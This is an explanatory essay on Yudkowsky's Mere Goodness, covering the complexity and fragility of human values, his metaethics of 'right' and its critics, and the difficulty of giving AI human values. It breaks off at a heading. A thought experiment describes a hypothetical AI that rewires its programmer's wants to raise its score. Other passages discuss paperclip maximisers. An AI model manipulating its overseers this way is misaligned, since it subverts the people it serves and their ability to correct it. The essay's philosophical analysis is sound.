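# Yudkowsky's Mere Goodness: the complexity of human values, the meaning of "right", and Friendly AI

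## The book and its claim that human values are complex and fragile

*Mere Goodness* is a collection of 35 short essays about human values by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The essays began as posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, most of them from 2007 to 2009, and belong to a much larger series known as "the Sequences". In March 2015 MIRI published a large part of that series as a single ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. *Mere Goodness* is the fifth of the ebook's six books. Rob Bensinger, who wrote the new introductions, counted 333 blog essays and five supplementary ones in his release note for the ebook.

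*Mere Goodness* has three parts, or sequences, according to its contents page on the website Read the Sequences. "Fake Preferences" has seven essays, mostly criticisms of theories that reduce all values to one. "Value Theory" has 17, on subjects ranging from the meaning of moral words to what would make the future good. "Quantified Humanism" has 11, on when to trust calculation over feeling. In *Ends*, the book's introduction, Bensinger describes value theory as the study of what people care about, including going to the movies with a friend as well as conventional morality. He writes that the history of moral theory is full of single guiding principles that failed.

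A *terminal value* is something a person wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental value* is something a person wants only for what it leads to. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it, and an *expected utility maximiser* is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. Bensinger notes that humans are not expected utility maximisers because they do not pursue consequences consistently enough. Yudkowsky cared about these ideas because he wanted to know how to build *Friendly AI*, his name for a superintelligent AI whose goals make its effects good for humanity. His stock example of failure is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imagined, highly capable AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible.

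The book's account of value rests on two theses, and a reader can accept the first but doubt the second. The first, *complexity of value*, is that no short rule captures everything humans value. The second, *fragility of value*, is that leaving out even one part of human value can destroy most of the worth of a future shaped by the rest.

### One value or many

The opening essay, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, starts with a conversation in which the futurist Greg Stock argued that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. The pill would provide the enjoyment of discovery without the discovery, though the two nearly always come together. If joy were all that Yudkowsky wanted from science, he would have no reason to refuse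 the pill.

He does not deny that happiness counts. He sees no value in a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever sees them. He seems to value discovery only when it is real and someone takes joy in it. He would stay out of a simulated world even if another pill could make him forget that it was a simulation, so his objection is not just to knowing that the joy was fake. Happiness plays some part in most human choices, and may even be the most important part of all of them, but anyone who reduces every value to happiness has the heavy burden of showing that it is the *only* consequence that counts. The conversation is weak evidence about people in general, because it had two participants and the other one apparently did not share his reluctance.

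Yudkowsky argues that intelligent people keep proposing a single principle because they do not actually use it to make their decisions. In *Fake Selfishness* he describes a man who said he was purely selfish and urged Yudkowsky to be selfish too. Yudkowsky objected that a selfish man should prefer altruistic neighbours, since he can exploit them. The man answered that selfish people play a productive role in the economy and leave his property alone. Yudkowsky then asked whether he had set out to be selfish and found that preaching selfishness was the most selfish thing he could do, or had wanted to convert people and looked for a selfish reason afterwards. The man conceded that it might be the latter.

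*Fake Morality* makes the same kind of charge against the believer who says that without fear of hell, nothing would stop people from murdering each other. Nobody worries in this way about what would stop people from eating pork. A believer who is frightened by the thought of God no longer punishing murder must already abhor murder for other reasons. Yudkowsky also imagines two philosophers, one who recommends selfishness because it makes society better off, and another who recommends altruism because kind people end up happier and more popular. If we ignore their recommendations and look only at their reasons, the first philosopher is arguing from everyone's good.

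In *Fake Utility Functions* (December 2007), Yudkowsky uses this to test anyone who proposes a one-line goal for a superintelligence. Suppose somebody proposes that the AI should maximise complexity. Asked what would happen to a mother's love for her daughter, they reply that the AI would protect it because the relationship between parent and child is very complex. Yudkowsky objects that an AI really searching for complexity would also check whether anything else was more complex than parental love. He adds that someone who valued complexity above all would defend a mother's love because it adds complexity, whereas the proposer defends complexity because it protects love, which shows that love is what matters to them.

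The test catches a common mistake, but it proves less than it may seem to. A physicist can cite the tides as evidence for a theory of gravity without believing that gravity exists for the sake of the tides. Likewise, a moral theorist can cite parental love as evidence for a principle, because the principle explains why such love is good, and still hold that the principle is more basic. But the theorist must also look for cases that don't suit the principle. A person who accepts every consequence of the principle, however ugly, passes the test. Yudkowsky admits this, but takes comfort in thinking that such a person will convince nobody else.

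Yudkowsky bases his positive case on evolution. His 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, which is not part of *Mere Goodness*, contains the core of the argument. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but no human being had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and sex is pleasurable whether or not it will produce children. Humans instead inherited many separate drives, each of which tended to help reproduction in ancestral conditions. People therefore value for their own sake things that evolution favoured only because they helped genes spread. A mother, for example, loves her daughter without deriving that love from anything else. Yudkowsky therefore describes the human mind as "a thousand shards of desire" and claims that human values have high *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a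 given thing. He writes that one should no more expect to compress morality into a simple function than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits.

*Complexity of value*, a later Less Wrong entry that Yudkowsky edited with others, gives a more careful version of the claim. It includes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for themselves, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Valuing freedom only because it makes people happier would not protect it. A happiness maximiser with little power might give people a little more freedom, but one with enough power would create a large number of brains at maximum happiness without including freedom in its plan. Yudkowsky also argues that far fewer than one in 1,024 of all possible 1,000-byte strings have a description even ten bytes shorter, so an attempt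 to compress any given long list will almost certainly fail.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because human values came from a physical process whose rules may be quite simple, and so are not an arbitrary string. Yudkowsky allows that a short program might in principle pick out human values by re-running evolution until something like humanity appeared. That program would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard whole sentient races on the way, so he limits the thesis to methods that people could feasibly and acceptably use. The statement about Kolmogorov complexity could therefore be false if read literally. The version worth defending is that nobody has found, or is likely to find, a short, usable description of human values.

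*High Challenge* (December 2008) is one of two further essays on what a good future needs besides pleasure. Yudkowsky starts from the prophecy that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. But games take effort too, so somebody will write programs to get the player past the hard parts, until the player just sits in front of a screen that reads "YOU WIN". He concludes that some goals have to be good to pursue as well as good to reach. Curing cancer is worthwhile for the result alone, so someone who had spent twenty years looking for a cure would still buy it from an alien for thirty dollars.

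Yudkowsky is much less sure about pain. The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish all suffering, and Yudkowsky writes in *Serious Stories* (January 2009) that this is very probably feasible. As evidence against George Orwell's suggestion that people can imagine happiness only as relief from something worse, he cites people born unable to feel pain, who, as far as he has heard, do not find modest pleasures unbearable. He prefers a "path of courage" on which humanity gets rid of the pain that breaks people and keeps some heartbreak. But he suspects that this path may attract him only because it is the smaller change, and he ends the essay with "I don't know."

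### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists disagree, because they hold that only pleasure is good in itself. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (2023) defends a strong form of this view in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*. She argues that felt goodness is what "intrinsically good" means, and that people observe it directly whenever they feel pleasure. She accepts the awkward consequences, including that a torturer's pleasure is good in itself, though she holds that the harm that comes of such a disposition far outweighs it.

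Yudkowsky's refusal to take the pill expresses a feeling he has when he imagines taking it, but Rawlette holds that the value of a state depends on how it feels to the person in it, not on how anyone feels when picturing it from outside. She also has an explanation for the reluctance. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into an "experience machine" that gave them any experiences they liked. Such a machine would cut its users off from information about their own future and from any means of acting on it, so a sensible hedonist has good instrumental reasons to distrust it. If we stipulate that those dangers are absent and that nobody outside needs our help any more, refusing to plug in looks much less wise.

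Rawlette's argument has two gaps. First, she points out that it would be incoherent to call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way. This would show that pleasure is good in itself, but not that knowledge and friendship aren't. To conclude that only pleasure is, she also needs the claim that felt goodness supplies the essential content of the concept, which a believer in many values will reject. Second, Yudkowsky can largely accept her explanation of the reluctance. He agrees that people came to love truth because it was useful, but denies that this origin makes the love any less terminal now. Pleasure and pain have the same sort of origin, since on Rawlette's own account pain is how the mind represents harm.

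Still, she has found a weakness in the argument. The pill, the mother's love and the evolutionary story are all evidence about what people want. Yudkowsky calls it a descriptive fact that human morality is complicated, and even according to the later Less Wrong entry, nobody can settle the complexity thesis without a worked-out metaethics, an account of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. If Rawlette is right, someone who values real discoveries over the feeling of having made them is making a mistake, however complex the psychology behind that preference. A fact about what people want settles what is worth wanting only if worth depends in some way on human wants. Yudkowsky thinks it does, and he tries to explain how in his theory of "right".

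### One missing value

*Value is Fragile* (January 2009) is the essay that Yudkowsky says relies on more of his earlier writing than any other. Its thesis is that a future without detailed inheritance from human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". He declines to write out the full defence, which would take him through three quarters of his posts, but the argument has roughly these premises:

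1. Human value has many dimensions, and they do not follow from one another.
2. Intelligence does not bring these values with it. The human dislike of repetition, for example, is a quirk of one species. Most expected utility maximisers would explore their options just as much as was efficient and then repeat the best one indefinitely.
3. Valuable things appear in the long run only because something that values them acts to bring them about. A mind without a given value will not restore it, since by its own standards nothing is missing.
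4. On some dimensions, a total loss cancels the worth of everything else.

Yudkowsky supports the fourth premise with three imagined minds. The first has nearly all of human value but no boredom, so it replays a single perfect experience forever. The second wants the feelings humans enjoy but does not care whether they refer to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not certain that this third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. He also says that more than one of the possible losses would be fatal, but not all of them, a qualification that his critics and followers tend to forget.

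Some readers may find this parochial and be happy to leave the future to strange beings with purposes of their own. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome such a future too, but that a taste for variety and strangeness is itself a human value. A future without any human values would be filled with paperclips, not the strange beings these readers imagine.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and whether that premise holds depends on how values combine. Suppose an optimiser has a budget of 100 to divide between two goods, *a* and *b*, and has learned to count only *a*. The true value might be the square root of the product of *a* and *b*, or it might be the square root of *a* plus the square root of *b*. In both cases, the best split is 50/50.

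| Split (*a*/*b*) | Value if √(*ab*) | Share of best | Value if √*a* + √*b* | Share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50 | 100% | 14.1 | 100% |
| 60/40 | 49 | 98% | 14.1 | 99% |
| 90/10 | 30 | 60% | 12.6 | 89% |
| 99/1 | 9.9 | 20% | 10.9 | 77% |
| 100/0 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 71% |

If total value is the product of the goods, an optimiser that pursues only *a* destroys all of it, while one that slightly favours *a* does very little harm. If total value is the sum of the goods, even an optimiser that pursues only *a* loses just 29 per cent. Value is therefore fragile only if the goods multiply, or nearly do, and the optimiser pushes to the extreme.

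### Do values multiply?

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) in the collection *Better Futures*, is the fullest recent treatment by philosophers, and it argues that they probably do. A future of happy, free clones would fall far short of the ideal, and so would one of diverse, happy drones engineered for their tasks. The essay's toy model calculates the value of the future by multiplying several independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021. With five random factors, the average future scores about 0.03, a future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of the others scores 0.48.

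The toy model assumes its conclusion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill do not rely on it. They consider the main ways a moral view can value futures and ask which are "easygoing", meaning that a wide range of futures comes close to the best. If value grows in proportion to resources, a great future has to use nearly all reachable resources in nearly the best way. If value has a ceiling, whether a view is easygoing depends on the details. On one natural version, which scores good and bad things separately, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars can miss half the possible value because one part in 10²² of what it makes is bad. Only a narrow group of views is easygoing, and these have odd implications of their own.

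Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument supports Yudkowsky's idea of a narrow target, but their claim differs from his more than it seems to. They measure value by gambles. A future has less than half the value of the best feasible one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than getting the first future for certain. By this measure, a future can score 3 per cent and still be wonderful for everyone who lives in it, whereas Yudkowsky predicted a future so dull that nobody would mourn its loss. Inheriting human values would also not be enough to avoid the flaws on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list, because humans could easily make those mistakes with their values intact. For example, people might fill the universe with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship also mattered, or give everyone rich and striving lives when only bliss mattered.

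### Hand-picked errors and human paperclippers

The researcher Katja Grace raised the most direct objection to the three imagined minds. Each results from someone writing out a description of value and forgetting an entire item, such as consciousness, which is like describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A system that had learned about faces from many examples would get them slightly wrong in other ways, and its results would mostly still look like faces. Whether an AI can learn values this way is a separate question, but Grace is surely right that we can learn little about small errors in general from three deletions. In the two-goods example, giving *b* slightly too little weight is a very different mistake from giving it none.

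Grace also questions how strongly, and for how long, the AI would optimise. The fragility argument seems to assume an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values for ever. If AI instead gains influence gradually while people keep correcting it, the result depends on whether the corrections keep pace. Many existing agents, including corporations, do not share broad human values, and law and social pressure restrain them to some extent. Grace does not claim that this will go well. She argues that it depends on how large the different effects are, which is an empirical question, and says she had seen little analysis of it.

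In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) sets out what he considers the nearest thing to a formal argument for fragility, under the name "extremal Goodhart". A slightly wrong measure of value may agree with the right one across all the familiar options, but a very powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the two may no longer agree. A top score on the wrong measure would then be no evidence of real value, and one should expect the outcome to contain about as much of it as a random arrangement of matter. This would answer Grace, since it covers small errors as well as deletions. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because it still has to be shown when and why the two measures stop agreeing.

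Carlsmith worries mainly about what follows if the fragility argument works, since nothing in it is specific to AI. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with life in an experience machine, and these are two of the three futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, these friends are paperclip maximisers relative to him. The same would be true of two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, relative to each other, and might be true of a person and the same person a few years later. Humans might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

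Carlsmith expects that a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they had the power, and he does not conclude that humans are paperclippers to one another. This expectation is a problem for the fragility thesis, because whatever keeps people from ruining the future in each other's eyes might keep some AIs from ruining it too. Human wants may saturate, for instance, so that a person who has enough leaves room for what others value. Carlsmith asks whether an AI's values could be made to saturate as well.

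## What "right" means: the metaethics and its critics

The claims that human values are complex and fragile are about what people want. To say what is worth wanting, Yudkowsky needs a theory of what moral words mean, and the first ten essays of *Value Theory* build towards one. He states it most fully in *The Meaning of Right*, a long blog post from July 2008 that the book leaves out. He holds that "right" refers to one particular question, which human minds embody and nobody can write down. Whether an act is right depends on how well it answers that question, regardless of what anyone wants.

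### Reasoning from inside a mind

*Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* starts with knowledge rather than morality. People believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen on thousands of earlier days. If someone asks why the future should resemble the past, the natural answer is that it always has, but this assumes the same thing again. More observation does not help, because what people learn from it depends on what they already believed. Suppose nine draws from an urn produce three red balls and six white ones. Someone who thinks the urn-maker picked the chance of red at random will give the next ball a 4/11 probability of being red. Someone who thinks the urn began with ten balls of each colour will say 7/11. A mind could even expect whatever has happened often to stop happening. If asked why it kept using a method that always failed, it would give a similarly circular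 defence, that the method had never worked before.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can justify their thinking from scratch to a listener who assumes nothing, because such a listener could no more reason than a rock could. People can still examine their methods of reasoning, but only by using those methods. They can ask how well Occam's Razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, has worked so far, and why evolution might have produced brains that follow it. The sequel, *My Kind of Reflection*, also defends using induction to judge induction.

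To show how this differs from ordinary circular reasoning, he imagines a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Nothing explains how the writing could have come to match real helium atoms. But natural selection explains how brains came to match the world, because it would soon have removed animals that expected the opposite of whatever usually happened. Someone who examines the method honestly could also end up rejecting it. Yudkowsky admits that he has no exact test to separate good loops from bad ones, and relies on common sense.

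He treats morality in the same way, using one part of it to correct another. Suppose a man says his disgust at interracial marriage is a moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that no rule tells people to obey their intuitions, and argues that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent.

The comparison is incomplete, though, because Yudkowsky does not believe in moral facts outside humanity that brains could have evolved to detect. Natural selection favoured animals that could tell where lions were, which gives us some reason to trust brains about lions. That explanation distinguished induction from the sheet of paper, but it is not available for ethics, so he needs a different account of how a moral judgement can be true.

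### Minds that no argument can move

If all reasoning starts from a mind, it matters which minds are possible. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* repeats a counting argument from *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, the essay before the sequence. A trillion bits are enough to specify about two to the trillionth power different minds, so any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. The number of chances is poor evidence that such a claim is false, since the claim that every even number has an even square covers infinitely many cases and is true in all of them.

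Yudkowsky's physical argument is better. When a mind accepts an argument, something physical happens, such as a transistor outputting +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under that transistor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. An argument that convinced every possible mind would have to stop the little man, even though nothing in the machine was built to stop him.

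*Created Already in Motion* makes a related point with a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts two premises and accepts that they imply a conclusion, but will not accept the conclusion. Achilles keeps adding premises, but no premise can give the tortoise the habit of drawing conclusions, which it lacks. Yudkowsky invents the word "fuzzle" for the moral case. A mind might believe that pulling toddlers off train tracks is fuzzle and that a toddler is on the tracks, and still do nothing. It will act only if it is already disposed to do whatever it considers fuzzle.

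Both arguments apply to arithmetic too, since the engineer could also build a machine that rejects 2 + 2 = 4. They therefore cannot show that morality is less objective than arithmetic. A moral realist, who believes that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, can accept that some minds would never recognise them. The more important difference between morality and arithmetic is that a machine that cannot add will often fail at its own projects, while a paperclip maximiser that cares nothing for children can still be excellent at making paperclips.

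### Prime numbers and hidden judges

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* describes a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members accept heaps of 23 and 29 but cannot explain why. An ancient leader proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and educated members of the species took centuries to reject his claim. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The story never mentions prime numbers, but readers can work out that a heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime, that 91 is 7 × 13 and that 1,957 is 19 × 103.

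Some of the species' philosophers, the Heap Relativists, mistakenly say that opinions about heaps are just changing fashions. But 91 was never prime, even when everyone admired it. Most other pebble-sorters mistakenly think that a superintelligent AI would be too clever to build a heap of 8. The AI could know everything about prime numbers and have no wish to make prime heaps. Yudkowsky uses the story to separate the claim that moral questions have true answers, which he accepts, from the claim that every intelligent mind will care about those answers, which he rejects. The story makes true answers look easier to find than they are, since primeness has a one-line definition and human values, by his own account, have no short definition.

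*2-Place and 1-Place Words* discusses words that depend on an unstated judge. "Sexy" can work as a function with two inputs, the admirer and the admired, even though it seems to name a property of the person admired. If we pick one admirer's standard and give it a name such as "Sexiness_20934", we can apply it to anyone, and the function needs only one input. A creature with different tastes uses another standard, so it does not disagree with us about Sexiness_20934.

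*The Meaning of Right* treats "right" as a one-input word, which takes the act being judged but not the mind of the person judging it. Yudkowsky imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. If "right" depended on the current state of his brain, killing would become right once the pill took effect. He says killing would still be wrong, because "right" would still refer to a standard based on whether anyone died, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. Judgments by this standard can be true even though rightness is not a separate physical ingredient of the world. Similarly, 17 objects divided by 5 leave a remainder of 2, though inspecting any one of the objects would not reveal a "2".

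### The two calculators

The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky whether his view was that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky said it was not, and wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* in August 2008 to explain why.

He begins with an AI whose programmer tries to give it the goal "Do what I want". Suppose it scores 20 points when the programmer weakly wants X and 20 units of X exist, and 60 points when the programmer strongly wants Y and 30 units of Y exist. If X is hard to get and Y is easy, the AI will alter the programmer to want Y strongly and then make a great deal of Y, which might be iron atoms. Capping the score would not solve the problem, because the AI would still gain by making the programmer want something it could certainly supply. Forbidding all changes to the programmer's mind would not work either, because even talking to the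 programmer changes it. Hardly anyone would call a future produced this way good, which suggests that when people ask what is good, they are not asking how to make wants and outcomes match.

He then compares two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", one calculates 2 + 3, so its answer should be 5. The other calculates what it will itself display, so any number it shows is correct. Yudkowsky says people are like the first calculator. A person deciding what to do asks how to keep friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and about a thousand other things. If the person were instead asking "What will I decide?", any decision would be right.

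Ord's summary is closer to the theory than the calculator example makes it seem. *The Meaning of Right* says that the standard includes whatever moral arguments would persuade a person who heard them, so Yudkowsky also cares about how a better-informed self would judge. But he doesn't think the word "should" is about that self's reactions, as it is in Ord's formula. He thinks those reactions help to show which question a person is asking, and that the question itself is about friends, fun and freedom.

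Yudkowsky uses the same idea to answer the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that for any natural property, we can sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Yudkowsky says that "right" and the enormous standard in people's heads are two names for the same thing. Asking why the standard is right is therefore like asking why 4 equals 4, and the question seems open only because nobody can write the standard out. This is a reasonable answer to Moore, since people could also sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before they knew that it was. But it shows only that "right" could refer to such a standard, and we would need other evidence to conclude that it does.

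*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the theory to a meeting between humanity and a paperclip maximiser. Both want a substance that can cure a fatal human disease or make paperclips, and each can cooperate or defect by grabbing more of it. If both cooperate, humanity saves twice as many people as if both defect, and the maximiser gets two paperclips instead of one. If only the maximiser defects, it gets three paperclips and nobody is saved. If only humanity defects, it saves 50% more people than under mutual cooperation and the maximiser gets nothing. Readers tend to sympathise with both players in the usual version, where both are human prisoners. Hardly anyone thinks a few paperclips are worth a single life, so the temptation to defect is much stronger here. The maximiser isn't mistaken about what is right, because it considers only how many paperclips its actions will produce.

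It might not pity the patients either. *Sympathetic Minds* describes empathy as a mechanism that evolved in humans, who understand each other partly by using their own brains as models. A mind built differently might predict human suffering accurately and feel nothing about it.

### Is this relativism?

Many readers have thought so, because each speaker's own values seem to determine what the speaker's "right" refers to. A pebble-sorter who used the word in the same way would be talking about prime numbers. To judge the charge, we need to distinguish what a word means from what fixes its meaning. The philosopher Saul Kripke gives the example of a metal bar near Paris that used to fix the length of a metre. "One metre" did not mean "as long as that bar, whatever happens to it". If someone had heated the bar, it would have become longer than a metre, and everyone's height in metres would have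 stayed the same. In Yudkowsky's theory, human minds fix which question "right" refers to, much as the bar fixed the length of a metre. But the question is not about those minds, so a pill that changed everyone's values would not change the answer.

Yudkowsky is a relativist if relativism means that what "right" refers to depends on who is speaking, but not if it means that an act is right for anyone who approves of it. This is a dispute about the word "relativism", and settling it would not change the theory's consequences.

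One problem concerns disagreement. Suppose Bob opposes abortion and Jane supports it, and no fact or argument could ever change either mind. Yudkowsky's theory implies that they are asking different questions and that each may be answering correctly, although they seem to disagree about the same thing. The theory has a similar problem with moral progress. Yudkowsky says that people who enslaved defeated enemies were making a moral mistake. He can condemn them by his own standard in any case, but they were mistaken about *their* question only if it would have led them to reject slavery after hearing all the arguments.

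Another question is what morality can offer someone who does not already share it. Yudkowsky argues that an external authority would be no use, because if a great light in the sky ordered people to kill babies, they would still have to decide whether to obey. This argument works well against a moral law that consists of commands, but less well against Rawlette's hedonism, which is based on how pain feels. If she is right, a mind that has never felt pain lacks a human concern and is also unaware of a moral fact.

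### What could a moral judgement be checked against?

If a calculator gives 1,959 for 19 × 103, anyone can check the answer by counting 19 rows of 103 pebbles. Counting would reveal the error even if every calculator made it. A person who doubts a moral judgement can only think again or ask other people, whose judgements come from the same sort of brain. If all humans had a moral flaw that no argument could bring them to recognise, then by Yudkowsky's theory it would not be a flaw, because it would be part of what "right" means. He accepts that morality has no foundation outside humanity. He can still allow for a great deal of error, since people do not fully know their own standard and have not heard most of the arguments. But a realist, unlike Yudkowsky, thinks that humanity could be wrong even after perfect reflection.

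In a later essay, *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky calls rightness a "logical referent", like the product of two numbers. If a table holds one heap of two apples and another of three, the product is six, though nobody would find a six by grinding up the table. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied in *Morality Isn’t Logical* that mathematicians can check a proof and then stop worrying that another proof will show the opposite. Dai argued that we have no such way to check moral arguments, and that people constantly overturn them with other moral arguments. Dai wrote that, for all anyone knows, a person thinking about fairness is on a random walk, and would have reached quite different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in another order or in another mood.

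A commenter under Dai's post pointed out that the Pythagoreans reasoned badly about numbers, yet later mathematicians did better. That is fair, but it shows only that careful moral reasoning might be possible one day. According to another comment, people looking for the right decision theory can at least hope that it will be simple. If values are as complex as Yudkowsky says, moral philosophers can't hope for a simple theory.

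Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, sided mostly with Yudkowsky in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013). He agreed that if three people find a pie in unclaimed territory, a third each is fair, even if one of them wants all of it. He objected to Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgement is logic "all the way down", because logic needs axioms, and logic alone cannot show that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Pigliucci thinks the axioms come from the biology of social animals such as humans. Yudkowsky also says that evolution explains why humans have these values, but he does not think evolution makes saving a child right. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether to count the source of the axioms as part of morality, which is largely a verbal question.

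Pigliucci was less convincing against Dai. He noted that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, which has no mathematical proofs, and that climate change is real even though people deny it. But researchers can test claims about the climate against observations of it, and Dai was asking what moral claims can be tested against. One might answer that changes of mind due to mood are mistakes, but then Yudkowsky's theory needs a way to tell mistakes from improvements.

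### Do people share one question?

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky gives up on a morality that would persuade every mind, but he doubts that any present disagreement among "neurologically intact" humans is beyond resolution, because they share a common psychology and a taste for symmetry and simplicity in moral arguments. Two people who argue about what is right may each be defending a rough guess at what both would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He concedes that this knowledge and thought might not bring them any closer together, and that a psychopath who demanded the whole pie might never agree.

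Yudkowsky's evidence supports some overlap between people's values, which few would deny, but it does not establish that everyone would arrive at the same values. He can treat psychopaths as exceptions, but it is harder to do that with ordinary people who care strongly about purity or revenge, since nothing is obviously wrong with their brains.

Even one person may not mean a single question by "right". Suppose Bob holds inconsistent moral views, and any of three series of arguments would make them consistent, each in a different way. After hearing any one of the three, he would keep his conclusions whatever he heard next. The theory gives no way to determine which series would reveal what Bob had meant by "right" all along. We can identify a calculator's malfunctions by reference to what its designers intended. The only "designer" of the human brain was natural selection, whose standard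 is the spread of genes, and Yudkowsky rightly refuses to use that as a guide to morality. He says the ideal standard exists only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent", so he admits the difficulty but doesn't resolve it. The objection is substantive, and it also threatens coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown further together.

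In another essay from the same series as *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith compares Yudkowsky's outlook with C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and feared that a few "conditioners" who did not believe in it would one day choose the values of every later generation. He gives the example of a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet to die for one's country. A father who believes this is like a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, but one who merely finds the belief useful treats his son as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. Carlsmith sees a resemblance between the conditioners and the programmers who, in Yudkowsky's picture, set a superintelligence's values.

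Carlsmith does not think such people must be tyrants. It might be frightening if the Tao did not exist, but that is no evidence that it does. He imagines a choice between creating Alice, who loves paperclips, and Bob, who loves joy. Creating Bob does not enslave him, because Bob still acts on his own motives, and everybody's motives have causes. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain would be quite different, and people can condemn that without believing in the Tao. For example, they can insist on consent and prefer thought experiments to direct changes to a person's neurons. Carlsmith warns that current AI training may be closer to rewiring Alice, since developers keep adjusting a system that may already have its own values.

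He still finds part of Lewis's worry hard to answer. If two people have different terminal values, it is unclear how one persuading the other differs from conditioning them. One could limit oneself to helping others see what follows from the values they already have, but a young child may not have settled values yet. If a parent teaches the child to share, there may be no fact about whether the child was "really" selfish all along. Carlsmith thinks that adults remain partly unformed too, and that friends, art and arguments continue to shape them. To that extent, other people help determine which question a person is trying to answer, so the person is not just discovering the answer to a fixed question.

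## Can an AI be given human values?

If "right" names a question that human minds embody and nobody can write out, no programmer can type it into a machine. People have often proposed raising an AI like a child instead, or showing it many labelled examples of what humans like. Yudkowsky argues in *Mere Goodness* that neither would work. He wrote more than a decade before ChatGPT, and the behaviour of language models now gives some evidence about his argument.

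### Kind parents for a machine

*Detached Lever Fallacy* takes its name from an old science-fiction series that Yudkowsky knew only by hearsay. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries a control lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers made the captain's mistake when they filled programs with entries such as "apple is-a fruit". The word "apple" is like the lever. It works on human readers because it sets off a great deal of machinery in their brains for recognising, holding and eating apples, and the programs had no such machinery.

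Loving parents are a lever in the same sense. An animal needs more genetic complexity to grow a fur coat in response to cold than to grow one regardless, because it also needs a way to sense the cold and a link from the sensor to the fur. Someone who sees only the cold and then the fur may think the cold alone produced the fur. Similarly, kindness tends to bring out kindness in children because they evolved to respond that way. Children also don't always copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages turn it into a true language with its own grammar. A paperclip maximiser raised by the same loving parents would still maximise paperclips. Programmers who wanted an AI to become kind when people treated it kindly would have to design that whole response, and Yudkowsky points out that it would be easier to make the AI kind unconditionally.

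People overlook the machinery because they can predict other minds without understanding it. In *Dreams of AI Design*, Yudkowsky notes that Aristotle thought humans were calm and contemplative because their large brains cooled their blood. Anyone who accepts this explanation still has to imagine being contemplative to predict what a "contemplative" mind will do. Likewise, a chess programmer can keep repeating that the program should make good, prudent moves, but will get nowhere without the idea of a search tree, which works through each player's possible replies. Yudkowsky would ask AI designers to explain what their system does, and why they expect it to, without citing humans as an example.

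Both essays assume that programmers write an AI's responses. The developers of language models instead train a large neural network to predict enormous amounts of human text, and the training produces machinery that nobody designed. These systems have learned far more from human culture than *Detached Lever Fallacy* would lead one to expect. Yudkowsky also joked about people who build "a massively parallel neural net" and are shocked when nothing much happens, and that joke no longer fits. But he was right that a system's response to its upbringing depends on how the system works, and a network can learn to predict the words of kind people without becoming kind.

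### Smiles and tanks

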